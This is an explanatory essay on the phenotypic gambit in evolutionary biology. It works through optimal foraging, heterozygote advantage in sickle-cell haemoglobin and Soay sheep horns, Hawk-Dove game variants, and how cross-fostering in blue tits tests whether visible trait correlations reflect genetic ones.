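# The phenotypic gambit and genetic constraints on adaptation

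## The phenotypic gambit and the genetics it leaves out

The phenotypic gambit is the working assumption in evolutionary biology that inheritance does not prevent a population from evolving the phenotype (the observable form or behaviour) that leaves the most offspring. Biologists who adopt it predict how organisms will look or behave by working out which phenotype that is. Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, named the assumption in 1984. Much of behavioural ecology, which studies behaviour as an adaptation to ecological and social conditions, depends on it. So does much of evolutionary game theory, which deals with cases where the success of one animal's behaviour depends on what the others do. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, have long been sceptical because the rules of inheritance can keep a population from reaching the phenotype that would leave the most offspring.

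### An optimum without genes

A made-up example shows how such predictions work. A parent bird flies to a patch of ground, gathers insects and carries them back to its nest. The longer it stays, the harder the remaining insects are to find, so suppose that t minutes in the patch yield 12t/(t + 2) insects: six after two minutes, eight after four, nine after six. The flight there and back takes T minutes. The number of insects that reach the nest per minute is then

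12t / [(t + 2)(t + T)]

and a little calculus puts the maximum at t = √(2T). With an eight-minute flight the best stay is four minutes, which brings in 0.67 insects per minute. A bird that stays two minutes delivers 0.60, and one that stays six delivers 0.64. The formula also predicts that a patch four times as far away should hold the bird twice as long, and an observer with a stopwatch can go and check. If more food means more surviving chicks, four minutes is the optimum, meaning the phenotype with the highest fitness among those the model treats as possible.

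This calculation leaves out heredity, so the answer is the same whether one gene or four hundred affect a bird's patience, and whether chicks inherit it from one parent or both. According to Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011), in *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, optimality models in general start from a range of heritable strategies and make no assumption about what causes the variation. Their users assume that the mechanism of inheritance does not affect the end point of selection.

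### Grafen's bet

Grafen set out the phenotypic gambit in "Natural selection, kin selection and group selection", a chapter of the textbook *Behavioural Ecology*. According to Yakubu's *The Altruism Paradox* (2013), the modeller imagines a single haploid locus with a distinct allele for each phenotype. A locus is a position on a chromosome, and alleles are alternative versions of the gene at that position. A haploid organism has one copy of each chromosome, so it has one allele per locus. Osinga and Marshall describe the gambit in the same terms and note that evolutionary modellers use it widely.

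Modellers who apply the gambit to the bird assume that there is a two-minute allele, a four-minute allele and a six-minute allele, and that every parent passes its own allele intact to every chick. The allele whose carriers raise the most chicks then grows more common until the others are gone. Modellers also proceed, in Grafen's words, "as if enough mutation occurred to allow each strategy to invade".

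Grafen wrote that the gambit, taken literally, "is usually false", and he called its adoption "a leap of faith". For the gambit to work, four conditions must hold, at least roughly: each strategy must breed true, mutation must supply the variants that the optimum requires, those variants must not bring unwanted changes in other traits, and selection must have enough time to finish before the environment changes.

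### What real inheritance adds

Birds are diploid, which means they carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. An individual with two copies of the same allele at a locus is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. Suppose that AA birds stay two minutes in the patch, Aa birds stay four, and aa birds stay six, and that the four-minute birds do best. When two Aa birds mate, on average only half of their chicks are Aa, while a quarter are AA and a quarter are aa. So as long as these are the only two alleles, selection cannot turn the whole population into four-minute birds. Biologists call this heterozygote advantage, and sickle-cell haemoglobin is the textbook example. The outcome also depends on dominance, the extent to which one allele masks the other in a heterozygote. If A masked a completely, Aa birds would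 stay two minutes, like AA birds, and no bird would stay four.

Most behaviour depends on more than one locus, so problems can also arise from combinations of alleles. In epistasis, the effect of an allele at one locus depends on which alleles are present at others. Two alleles that work well together in a parent may be separated when the parent makes eggs or sperm. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that a gene which raises a parent's fitness can lower the fitness of the offspring that inherit it, because they carry it alongside different genes.

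Other genes are not easily separated. Loci that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited as a block, which geneticists call linkage. In the ruff (a wading bird) and the white-throated sparrow, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end holds many genes together, so a male's mating behaviour and appearance are inherited together. *Divergent alternative mating tactics in convergent male reproductive morphs*, a paper on crickets, uses these birds as a contrast and presents this kind of inheritance as a way of keeping well-matched traits together that also makes it harder for new combinations to evolve. Traits can also be bound together through pleiotropy, in which one gene affects more than one trait. An allele that makes a bird more patient in the patch might also make it slower to flee from a hawk.

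The gambit also simplifies the supply of variants. Yakubu objects that models built on it treat a complex behaviour as the product of a single mutation, when it must have evolved through a great many small heritable changes. He suggests reading the imaginary haploid locus as one small step in a long series, which makes the assumption more believable for any given step. But this leaves open whether each step raises fitness, which is necessary for a population under selection to complete the series.

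Yakubu also objects to how altruism is modelled. Modellers usually set an allele for altruism against an allele for selfishness, but he interprets the field evidence as showing that one genotype produces either behaviour depending on circumstances. If he is right, the two behaviours do not come from competing alleles. A modeller using the gambit can answer part of this objection by treating the whole conditional rule ("help under certain conditions") as the strategy. But the gambit then requires heritable differences between rules, which field observations of who helped whom do not reveal.

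### How fast one trait responds

Traits such as staying time vary by degree and usually depend on too many loci to follow allele by allele. Quantitative genetics, the statistical study of such traits, works with variances instead. Suppose the variance of staying time among the birds is 0.40 minutes squared. Some of it comes from differences in age, hunger or weather, and some comes from genes. A parent passes on only one allele from each pair, so offspring mostly do not inherit effects that depend on the pair or on a particular combination of alleles across loci. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance that offspring inherit predictably from their parents and that selection can act on. If it is 0.12, the trait's heritability, h², is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30.

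Heritability enters the breeder's equation, which predicts the change in a trait over one generation:

R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, and the average of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the population average over one generation. If the birds average 3 minutes and the parents' weighted average is 3.5, then S is 0.5. With a heritability of 0.30, R is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the next generation averages 3.15 minutes. If S stayed constant, the population would need about seven generations to get from 3 minutes to 4. With a heritability of 0.05 it would need forty, and with a heritability of zero the average would not change. In practice S shrinks as the population nears the optimum, so the change becomes slower.

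The gambit amounts to setting h² at one. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, make this explicit. They assume a very large population, little variation in the trait at any one time, and offspring that copy their parents' trait value faithfully, an assumption that in their words "overlaps with the phenotypic gambit". From these they derive

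change in average trait = (variance of trait / average fitness) × (slope of fitness against trait)

Because a variance cannot be negative, the direction of change depends only on the fitness slope, and while the trait varies, change stops only where that slope is zero. Lowering heritability from 1 to a realistic 0.30 cuts the speed of change to less than a third but does not move the stopping point. For a single trait with a steady supply of additive genetic variance, a modeller who ignores genetics therefore loses little except the ability to predict how long the change will take.

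The gambit is riskier when two or more traits are involved. The genetic correlation between two traits measures how strongly inherited differences in one are associated with inherited differences in the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pleiotropy and linkage both produce it. If the genes for patience also make birds less watchful, selection for longer stays will reduce watchfulness as a by-product (a correlated response), and selection for watchfulness will shorten stays. Inheritance then affects the direction of evolution as well as its speed. To predict that direction, biologists need the G matrix, a table of the additive genetic variances and covariances of all the traits involved.

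### Two meanings of one term

Later writers have used Grafen's phrase for two different assumptions. *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* uses it to mean that natural selection leads to the optimal phenotype, which is close to the original meaning. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* uses it to mean that phenotypes adequately predict genotypes, so a researcher who finds a correlation between two visible traits may assume a similar genetic correlation. The guppies showed a link between boldness and survival at both the phenotypic and genetic levels, but according to the paper, laboratory conditions may make such agreement easier to find because they reduce environmental variation. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* combines both ideas, defining the gambit as the assumption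 that traits reflect their underlying genetics and that the details of those genetics hardly matter to the model.

Either assumption can be true while the other is false. The imaginary birds with alleles A and a would never all stay four minutes, even if their visible correlations matched their genetic correlations perfectly. A population may also be exactly at its optimum while its visible correlations differ from its genetic ones, perhaps because good feeding, rather than genes, makes some birds both more patient and more fertile. Evidence about correlations, such as the work on blue tits and Soay sheep, therefore bears directly on whether observers can infer genetics from appearances, but only indirectly on whether populations reach their optima. From here on, "the phenotypic gambit" without qualification has Grafen's original meaning.

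### Why the bet looked reasonable

Grafen's main reason for the gambit was practical. In 1984 biologists knew very little about which genotypes produced which behaviours, and according to Yakubu, Grafen thought population-genetic models of behaviour would be quite impossible without some such simplification. Behavioural ecologists relied on population genetics in principle, but Grafen wrote that their method "is designed to avoid doing genetics". Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) added a more positive argument, that treating an animal as if it were trying to maximize its fitness lets biologists set aside the many loci and alleles, interpret a feature of the animal as the solution to a problem, and state precisely what that problem is.

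Geneticists had objected to this approach from early on. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history of the field, they regarded genes as the right level for evolutionary questions and worried that game theory dealt only with selection, when chance, migration and mutation also change gene frequencies. John Maynard Smith, the theory's leading figure, responded by studying whether game theory and population genetics gave the same answers. They often differed, at least on whether selection raises the average fitness of a population. Selection does raise it in simple models with one locus, random mating and fixed fitnesses, but in 1964 Patrick Moran constructed a model with two loci in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak.

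Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, replied that such results are correct but do not address what field biologists mean by an optimum. Biologists compare the phenotypes an individual could have, given what an animal of its kind can do, whereas Moran's model varies the genotype frequencies in a population. Average fitness can therefore fall without contradicting the biologists' claim. To support that claim directly, Grafen linked the equations for gene frequencies to the individual's optimization problem through two conditions. There is "no scope for selection" when no gene frequency, and no weighted sum of gene frequencies, is changing. There is "no potential for selection" when no individual could leave more offspring by switching to another available phenotype.

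The birds with alleles A and a show that a population can meet one condition without meeting the other. At some mixture of the alleles, their frequencies stop changing, so there is no scope for selection. Yet every two-minute bird and every six-minute bird would do better by staying four minutes. A proof about populations that meet both conditions does not show that populations will come to meet them. Birch concludes that Grafen's formal links may be mathematically interesting but do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximization.

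Birch separates four claims that are all called fitness maximization. A claim may be about the average fitness of the population or the fitness of each individual given its options, and it may be about the equilibria populations reach or the direction in which they change. The gambit needs the claim that individuals maximize their fitness at equilibrium. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein offered a reply to the apparent counterexample of heterozygote advantage. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar, an analogy Birch discusses. The population makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details and moves on when a new mutation removes the obstacle, until it reaches a final stop that depends mainly on selection among phenotypes. In the bird example, a third allele whose homozygotes stay four minutes would breed true, and it could spread and replace both A and a. Birch accepts the logic but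 points out that it assumes the right mutations occur and selection keeps favouring the same thing throughout this slow process. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose mathematical results support the long-run view, state the second requirement themselves, and they expect only a short-term equilibrium in a population that has recently colonized a new habitat. Hammerstein's reply is therefore most persuasive for old traits in steady environments, but biologists cannot identify those traits from mathematics alone.

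### Four ways to lose the bet

A population may be unable to stay at the optimum when the fittest phenotype belongs to heterozygotes, or to some other combination of genes that reproduction breaks up in every generation. Selection can keep such a phenotype common, but the population goes on producing less fit ones.

A population may also approach its optimum slowly, or by a roundabout route, because it has little additive genetic variance in the direction that selection favours. *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* gives an example from bacteria selected for faster migration, where selection acted on several traits at once. The populations evolved in different directions in different growth media. According to the study, such a path can reflect how readily mutations change each trait, not only how much the bacteria would gain from improving it.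 A biologist who saw only the end result might well have attributed the difference to fitness benefits.

In other cases the observer misjudges what selection is doing. *Correlates of male fitness in captive zebra finches* found that males with a longer tarsus (the lower leg), a measure of body size, sired more eggs. By the breeder's equation, a heritable trait selected in this way should increase. But when the researchers split the association into genetic and environmental parts, the genetic part was close to zero and the environmental part was very strong. Good conditions probably produced males that were both large and successful. Genes for a longer tarsus brought little or no advantage, so the trait would not be expected to respond to selection.

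Finally, selection may be unable to reach a stable optimum because the intermediate steps reduce fitness. Suppose a longer stay in the patch helps only if the bird has a larger throat pouch to carry the extra insects. Either mutation alone is harmful, since the bird wastes time in the patch or carries useless weight. A bird with both would raise more chicks than any now in the population. Geneticists call this sign epistasis, because each mutation is helpful or harmful depending on whether the other is present. Selection removes each mutation when it appears alone, so the birds keep making short trips with small pouches.

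## Why the fittest genotype cannot take over in sickle-cell haemoglobin

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The gene for β-globin, one of its two kinds of subunit, has an ordinary allele, A, and a sickle-cell allele, S, which differs from A by a single change. People with two S alleles have sickle-cell anaemia, and without treatment most die before they are old enough to have children. People with one of each allele, called carriers, have at most mild anaemia. Where malaria is common, carriers also survive better than people with two A alleles. Like the imaginary birds that stayed four minutes in the patch, carriers there have the fittest genotype but do not breed true.

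### Allison's evidence

By the middle of the twentieth century, the S allele was puzzlingly common. Between 7 and 8% of African Americans carried it, although the deaths of SS people should have made it rare many generations earlier. The University of Delaware's *Background for the Article by A. C. Allison (1954)* gives the only explanation that seemed consistent with selection, that carriers must be fitter than both kinds of homozygote.

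An early hint of the reason came in 1946, when a British medical officer named Beet reported from Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) that malaria parasites were less common in people whose blood cells sickled. A few years later the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed that carriers of thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder, were resistant to malaria. According to the review *Biochemical and immunological mechanisms by which sickle cell trait protects against malaria*, the doctor Anthony Allison provided the first true test of Haldane's idea in 1954.

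Allison had noticed that carriers were most common in the parts of Africa with the most malaria, where they made up to 40% of the population. But malarial regions differ from others in many ways, so in 1953 he ran an experiment, infecting volunteers from the Luo people of the Lake Victoria region with malaria. Carriers had fewer parasites in their blood and less illness than AA volunteers. He then examined children in Buganda, in what is now Uganda, who had caught malaria naturally, and again found fewer parasites in carriers.

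According to the review *Sickle Cell Anaemia and Malaria*, carriers do catch malaria, but they tend to have fewer infected cells, seldom develop the life-threatening forms of the disease and very rarely die of it. In *Sickle Trait Hemoglobin Does Not Influence Anopheles Biting Rates*, Markwalter, Kimachas and colleagues (2026) tested whether mosquitoes bite carriers less. For 15 months in western Kenya, they used DNA to match the blood inside mosquitoes to the people it had come from. They found no such effect, so the protection must arise after the bite.

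The size of carriers' protection against malaria is clearest in hospital data. Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, uses a large Gambian study in which 7 of 619 children with severe malaria were carriers, compared with 66 of 510 children with mild illnesses. The odds of being a carrier were about one-twelfth as high in the severe group. *Quantitative trait locus analysis of parasite density* (2015) found a similar contrast, with carriers making up 23.7% of the general population but 1.5% of severe cases. Protection against milder malaria was much weaker, with carriers' odds reduced by only about half.

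The size of the carriers' advantage depends on how many children malaria kills. If a tenth of children would die of malaria without protection, Hedrick's method gives carriers an advantage of about 9% over AA people. Researchers who dated the S allele in Senegal assumed an advantage of 15%. Both figures are very large for human genes, which rarely give an advantage of more than a few per cent.

### The equilibrium and its cost

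If AS carriers have a fitness of 1, malaria lowers the fitness of AA people to 1 − s, and anaemia lowers that of SS people to 1 − t. Let q be the frequency of S among newborns and p = 1 − q the frequency of A. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a fraction p² of newborns are AA, 2pq are AS and q² are SS.

It helps to follow the alleles instead of the people. An A allele finds itself paired with another A with probability p and with an S with probability q, so the average fitness of its bearers is p(1 − s) + q, or 1 − ps. For an S allele the same reasoning gives p + q(1 − t), or 1 − qt. The frequencies stop changing when the two are equal, that is, when ps = qt, which gives

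q = s/(s + t)

This equilibrium is stable. When S is rarer than its equilibrium frequency, nearly all S alleles are in healthy carriers, so S spreads. When S is more common, too many of its copies are in SS children, so it declines.

The average fitness of the population is 1 − sp² − tq². Putting in the equilibrium frequencies turns this into 1 − st/(s + t), and the amount by which it falls short of the carriers' fitness is the segregation load:

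L = st/(s + t)

Suppose that s is 0.15 and t is 0.9. The frequency of S then settles at 0.15/1.05, or 0.143. About 73% of newborns are AA, 24% are carriers and 2% have sickle-cell anaemia. The load is 0.129, so average fitness is about 13% below that of the carriers. Six-sevenths of this loss falls on AA people, who each lose much less fitness than people with anaemia but are far more numerous.

Selection has raised average fitness from 0.85, its value without the S allele, to 0.871, a seventh of the way to the carriers' fitness of 1. With these two alleles, selection can raise it no further, because the equilibrium is the allele frequency at which average fitness is highest. Raising the frequency of S to one half would produce the most carriers that random mating allows, half of all newborns, but it would also make a quarter of newborns SS and lower average fitness to 0.74. The same would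 happen if only carriers had children in some generation. A population can therefore be at its peak average fitness while three-quarters of its members have a suboptimal phenotype, which is why Birch's distinction between population averages and individuals matters.

Observed frequencies match this calculation better in some places than in others. The review *Sickle Cell Disease in Children and Adolescents* puts carriers at about one person in five in Nigeria, slightly below the calculated figure. But Habibzadeh (2024), in *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency*, notes that in certain parts of Africa 40% of people are carriers and 4% are SS, which puts the frequency of S at 24%. His simulation assumed that malaria kills 15% of unprotected children, that carriers have tenfold protection, and that 85% of SS children die of anaemia. The frequency of S in the simulation settled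 at 13.9%. For S to reach 24% with t at 0.9, malaria would have to reduce the fitness of AA people by about 28%.

Habibzadeh suggests that S also protects against other diseases. When he added diseases that kill a quarter of children, and assumed that S cut the risk from them threefold, the equilibrium frequency rose to nearly 26%. The threefold protection was assumed rather than measured, so the simulation shows only that an effect of this size would be enough to explain the high frequencies. Those frequencies are compatible with heterozygote advantage, but nobody has fully explained what gives carriers their advantage in those places.

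### Ways out

The load lasts only while the population has no alleles other than A and S. Haemoglobin C comes from a different change at the same point in the β-globin gene, and people with two C alleles are well protected from malaria and do not get sickle-cell anaemia. Using data from Burkina Faso, Hedrick estimated the fitness of CC people at 1, of AS carriers at 0.98 and of AA people at 0.86. Two CC parents have only CC children, so C should eventually replace both other alleles. In Hammerstein's streetcar analogy, a population needs this kind of mutation to leave a temporary stop.

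In Hedrick's model, though, C takes over slowly. While C is rare, almost no one is CC, so its spread depends on its heterozygotes, which are less fit than CC people, at 0.94 for AC and 0.50 for SC. In a population where S has settled at a frequency of 0.12, a rare C allele has an average fitness of 0.88 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.50, or 0.887, compared with a population average of 0.875. This advantage of about 1.4% is enough for C to spread, but from a starting frequency of 1% it takes about 5,000 years to take over, twice as long as it would in a population without S. If SC people were as unfit as SS people, C could not spread, even though CC people are the fittest in the model. Hedrick puts the eventual gain in average fitness at about 11%, but the fitnesses he lists imply about 14%. His figures for SC and SS people are rough because he inferred them from how far their numbers fell short of expectation.

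Gene duplication could also remove this constraint. An error in copying DNA could put an A and an S side by side on one chromosome, and a person who inherited this double chromosome from both parents would make both kinds of haemoglobin and pass both A and S on to every child. Suppose that people with the double chromosome and an ordinary A are as fit as carriers. The double chromosome then does as well as S when paired with A, so it has an advantage over S and spreads if people who have it with an S are fitter than SS people. They probably are, since they have a working A. If having four copies of the gene does no harm in itself, the double chromosome would go on to replace both single ones, and the load would disappear.

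Neither route has worked in the populations that carry S today. One reason may be that S has not existed for long enough. Estimates of its age range from about 1,400 years for the Senegalese form to about 7,300 years for a single West African origin, and even the older estimate is only about 260 generations.

### The horns of Soay sheep

A gene for horns in sheep produces the same pattern as sickle-cell haemoglobin, but through competition for mates rather than resistance to a parasite. Soay sheep are a primitive breed living wild on the Scottish archipelago of St Kilda, where biologists have followed individual animals since 1985. Rams fight for ewes with their horns, and rams with bigger horns father more lambs. Yet about 13% of males grow only stubs, called scurs.

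Most of the variation comes from one gene, *RXFP2*, which has a large-horn allele, Ho⁺, and a small-horn allele, Hoᴾ. Almost all males with at least one Ho⁺ allele have normal horns, while about half of those with two Hoᴾ alleles have scurs. In 2013 Susan Johnston and colleagues compared breeding success and survival across the three genotypes. *Evolution and Genetics*, the sheep project's account at the University of Edinburgh, reports that males with at least one Ho⁺ allele bred more successfully each year and that males with at least one Hoᴾ allele lived longer. According to HuffPost, 75% of males with two Hoᴾ alleles survived each year, compared with 61% of those with two Ho⁺ alleles.

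If survival were the same at every age, a male with a 75% chance of surviving each year could expect four breeding seasons, counting the first, while a Ho⁺Ho⁺ male, with a 61% chance, could expect about 2.6. The Ho⁺Ho⁺ male would have to father over 50% more lambs per season to produce as many over his lifetime as the longer-lived male. Heterozygous males breed about as well as Ho⁺Ho⁺ males and survive about as well as HoᴾHoᴾ males, so they have the highest lifetime fitness. Like sickle-cell carriers, however, they do not breed true.

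Horn type alone would not reveal this, because heterozygous and Ho⁺Ho⁺ males both have normal horns. *Live fast, die young* (2006), an earlier study of the same sheep, sorted them by visible horn type and found that hornless females lived shorter lives and bred less. It suggested that opposing selection in males and females might maintain the variation. When Johnston's team instead sorted the sheep by genotype, they found evidence of heterozygote advantage in males and no effect on females.

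The cause of the survival difference is still unclear. Rams with large horns spend much of the mating season guarding ewes and fighting, which could exhaust them before winter. But EarthSky's *Big horns aren't always best* notes that heterozygous males breed just as successfully without the reduced survival, and that HoᴾHoᴾ males that grow normal horns also survive well. The gene may therefore affect survival in some way other than through horn size.

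### Hawks, doves and geese

Sickle-cell anaemia makes people ill regardless of how many others have it. In evolutionary game theory, an individual's fitness also depends on how others behave. The best-known model is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 2 units of fitness and an injury reduces fitness by 4. Two hawks fight until one is injured, so each gets (2 − 4)/2, or −1, on average. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves share it.

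An extended version adds a "goose", which is more aggressive than a dove but less aggressive than a hawk. A goose gives way to hawks and takes the resource from doves. When two geese meet, they threaten each other, back down and share.

Under the gambit, all three types breed true. Doves then die out, because geese do at least as well as doves against every opponent and better against most. The population settles at half hawks and half geese, with each type earning 0.5 per contest. If instead one locus controls aggression, with hawks and doves as the two homozygotes and geese as the heterozygotes, the population settles at about 55% hawks, 39% geese and 7% doves. Geese earn 0.52, hawks 0.36 and doves 0.07. Geese cannot spread any further because, like sickle-cell carriers, they are heterozygotes and do not breed true. Matings between geese keep producing the doves that selection removes.

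The result changes if two geese fight instead of sharing, at a lower cost of injury, 2 units.

| What two geese do | Model | Hawks | Geese | Doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Types breed true | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Share | Geese are heterozygotes | 54.6% | 38.6% | 6.8% |
| Fight | Types breed true | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Fight | Geese are heterozygotes | 64.4% | 31.7% | 3.9% |

When geese share, inheritance lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.4. When they fight, it raises the average from zero to about 0.07, because doves keep appearing and the other two types can win against them without a fight. The genetic obstacle therefore need not make the population worse off in a contest. The differences are also not always large enough to notice in the field. A biologist who counted 64% hawks would probably be satisfied with the gambit's prediction of 67%. The clearest evidence of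 a problem would be the doves, which should not exist under the phenotypic model.

### How common the problem is

Johnston told Science News (*For sheep horns, bigger is not better*, 2013) that biologists often overlook heterozygote advantage because there are so few examples of it. Gemmell and Slate (*Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity*, 2006) found that all the accepted examples involved resistance to disease, and added five more, all mutations in the fertility genes of domestic sheep. A ewe with one copy of any of these mutations has larger litters, but two copies impair the development of her eggs.

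Searches of whole genomes also find little evidence of heterozygote advantage. One method looks for stretches of DNA with unusually high variation around alleles of intermediate frequency, a sign that selection has kept two or more alleles in the population for a long time. Heterozygote advantage is one cause of such balancing selection, but there are others. The method picked out 60 of 13,400 human genes (0.45%), according to *heterozygote advantage* (senecio7, 2013), a blogger's notes on a review by Hedrick. Hedrick concluded that loci with heterozygote advantage can be only a small minority in any species.

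A theory published at about the same time predicts the opposite. Sellis, Callahan and colleagues (2011) argue in *Heterozygote advantage as a natural consequence of adaptation in diploids* that a substantial proportion of helpful mutations should be most helpful in a single copy. A new mutation is rare, so it occurs almost entirely in heterozygotes. The Petrov Lab (2011), the group behind the theory, explains on its blog that selection therefore acts on the mutation's effect in a single copy, and that two copies are not guaranteed to be better still.

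Their later paper illustrates this with an enzyme. Each copy of a gene makes 1 unit, so the organism has 2, and then the environment changes so that the best amount is 4. A mutant copy that makes 3 units gives heterozygotes exactly 4, but homozygotes get 6. A mutant copy that makes 2 units gives heterozygotes 3 and homozygotes the ideal 4, so it can take over completely. If fitness depends only on the distance from the best amount, a single mutant copy helps whenever it makes between 1 and 5 units. Heterozygotes are fitter than mutant homozygotes in the two-thirds of that range above 2⅓ units. The real proportion depends on how often large mutations occur, and a population that adapts through many small ones will seldom overshoot.

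Sellis, Kvitek and colleagues (2016), in *Heterozygote advantage is a common outcome of adaptation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, tested the prediction in yeast. They grew four diploid populations on very little glucose for between about 150 and 290 generations, and sequenced clones grown from 24 cells taken at around generation 125. In all four populations, the first beneficial mutations changed the number of copies of a stretch of DNA. There were three such mutations, one of which multiplied the genes for proteins that bring glucose into the cell. For each mutation, the researchers bred yeast carrying two copies and competed the different genotypes against a reference strain. The heterozygotes, which carry one copy, were the fittest for all three mutations.

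The evidence comes from only three mutations in one harsh environment, and starvation for a single sugar may favour the kind of large change that overshoots. Earlier experiments on yeast exposed to antifungal drugs found little or no heterozygote advantage. Sellis and colleagues answer that those experiments measured resistance instead of overall fitness, and so could have missed the harm done by two copies of a mutation. Unlike sheep and people, yeast in such cultures multiply by budding, without sex, so a heterozygous cell breeds true and its descendants can take over. The experiment shows that the fittest genotype is often a heterozygote, but it does not show a segregation load in the population.

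The genome scans and the yeast results can both be correct. senecio7 (2013), in *soft sweep*, summarizes a further prediction of the 2011 theory, that diploids adapt through a series of short-lived balanced states. A method that looks for ancient variation would miss most of these, and might well miss sickle-cell haemoglobin if the allele is only a few thousand years old. Hedrick's review adds that another common signal, long shared stretches of DNA around an allele, cannot distinguish balancing selection from a helpful allele that is still replacing the others. So the scans are good evidence that few genes stay in a balanced state for very long periods, but poor evidence about how many are in one at any given time.

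The longest-lasting candidates are the genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), whose proteins display fragments of viruses and bacteria to the immune system. A single population can have more than a hundred alleles of one such gene. A heterozygote displays a wider range of fragments, and Siljestam, Rueffler and Ispolatov (2024), in *Heterozygote advantage can explain the extraordinary diversity of immune genes*, built a model in which this advantage produces and maintains the diversity. *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity* (2026) argues that the diversity comes first. While there are few alleles, most individuals are homozygotes, so selection favours alleles that work well in a double dose, and heterozygotes gain little. Selection adapts each allele to work paired with a different one only after some other force has made the alleles diverse and homozygotes rare.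 The 2025 version of that paper notes that the number of MHC genes varies a great deal between and within species, so the duplications that could remove a heterozygote advantage do occur. If so, a load that persists for millions of years needs an explanation of why duplication has not removed it.

Most traits that behavioural ecologists study have further protection because many loci affect them. Suppose that two loci influence how long a bird stays in its patch, and that each "long" allele adds a minute to a minimum of two. A bird with two long alleles stays the ideal four minutes. If it is heterozygous at both loci, its chicks will vary. But it could instead have both long alleles at one locus and none at the other, and a population made up entirely of such birds breeds true. Heterozygote advantage therefore threatens the gambit most when one gene has a large effect, as in haemoglobin and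 horns.

### Grafen's "exceptional" cases

Grafen has described cases such as heterozygote advantage as "exceptional". Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, ask what supports this judgement. Alleles often interact, both within a locus and between loci, so biologists cannot assume that these interactions have a negligible effect on fitness. One could argue that research based on the gambit would not have succeeded so often if the exceptions were common. Okasha and Paternotte find this plausible, but they point out that the record of successful predictions then justifies the gambit, and Grafen's mathematics adds nothing to that justification. His formal links between selection and optimization hold even where heterozygotes are fittest, so they would still hold if genetic obstacles were everywhere.

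Okasha and Paternotte also explain how the links can survive such a case. Grafen told them that his phrase "no scope for selection" covers any allele that could conceivably exist, as well as those the population has. In this sense the sickle-cell equilibrium does have scope for selection, though it appears to have none, because an allele such as C would spread if it appeared. They regard this wider meaning as slightly peculiar, and it limits what a field biologist can learn from the theorem. A population may have to wait indefinitely for the right mutation, and in Hedrick's model C takes about 5,000 years to spread after it arrives.

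## Visible and genetic correlations in blue tits and Soay sheep

In the sickle-cell case, biologists know the gene, the alleles and roughly how fit each genotype is. For most traits they know none of this. They measure animals, find for instance that the aggressive ones also take more risks, and reason about evolution from that correlation. This relies on the phenotypic gambit in its later sense, the assumption that visible correlations can stand in for genetic ones. Geneticists call this Cheverud's conjecture, after James Cheverud, who proposed the substitution in 1988. If it holds, it saves a lot of work, because estimating a phenotypic correlation requires only measurements, while estimating a genetic one requires measurements of many animals whose relatedness is known.

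### The parts of a phenotypic correlation

Two traits can vary together because the same genes affect both or because the same conditions do. For traits x and y,

r_P = h_x h_y r_A + e_x e_y r_E

Here r_P is the phenotypic correlation, r_A the genetic correlation, and r_E the environmental correlation, which covers everything that offspring do not inherit predictably. The weights come from the heritabilities, where h_x is the square root of the heritability of x and e_x is the square root of one minus that heritability.

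Suppose that genes for large size tend to make chicks duller, so that r_A between size and brightness is −0.6. Suppose also that well-fed nests produce chicks that are both larger and brighter, so that r_E is 0.5. If both traits have a heritability of 0.25, then

r_P = 0.25 × (−0.6) + 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.15 + 0.375 = 0.225

Large blue tit chicks are brighter on average, although the genes that make them large also make them duller. Good feeding can hide a similar trade-off in crickets and water fleas.

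The error changes the predicted response to selection. If the parents of the next generation are one standard deviation larger than average, brightness should fall by 0.15 standard deviations (h_x h_y r_A = −0.15). A biologist who used r_P instead of r_A would predict a rise of 0.06. With heritabilities of 0.8, the same two correlations would give an r_P of −0.38, which has the same sign as r_A.

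The substitution therefore works when heritability is high. Cheverud argued that environmental effects mostly act through the same developmental pathways as genetic effects, and in the same direction, so that r_E resembles r_A. If r_E and r_A are equal, r_P is the same as both when the traits have equal heritabilities and slightly weaker when they don't. With heritabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, for instance, r_P is 89% of r_A. The substitution could therefore work even for traits with low heritability, depending on how food, weather and parental care affect them.

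### Swapping chicks between nests

Chicks from one brood share both genes and a nest, so their resemblance alone cannot separate the two influences. Researchers separate them by cross-fostering, swapping some of the chicks between two nests soon after hatching. Some siblings then grow up apart, and each chick shares its nest with unrelated foster nestmates. If large chicks tend to have dull siblings in the other nest, the genetic correlation between size and brightness is probably negative. If large chicks tend to have bright foster nestmates, the nest is producing a positive correlation.

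Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, used a large cross-fostering experiment to study four colour traits and two skeletal traits in wild blue tits. The colour traits had little heritable variation but depended on the shared nest, while the skeletal traits showed the opposite pattern. The shared nest produced positive correlations between all the traits, which obscured negative genetic correlations between some colour and skeletal traits. The researchers concluded that biologists cannot make the gambit for these traits, and suspected the same would be true wherever traits trade off against each other or parents strongly affect their young.

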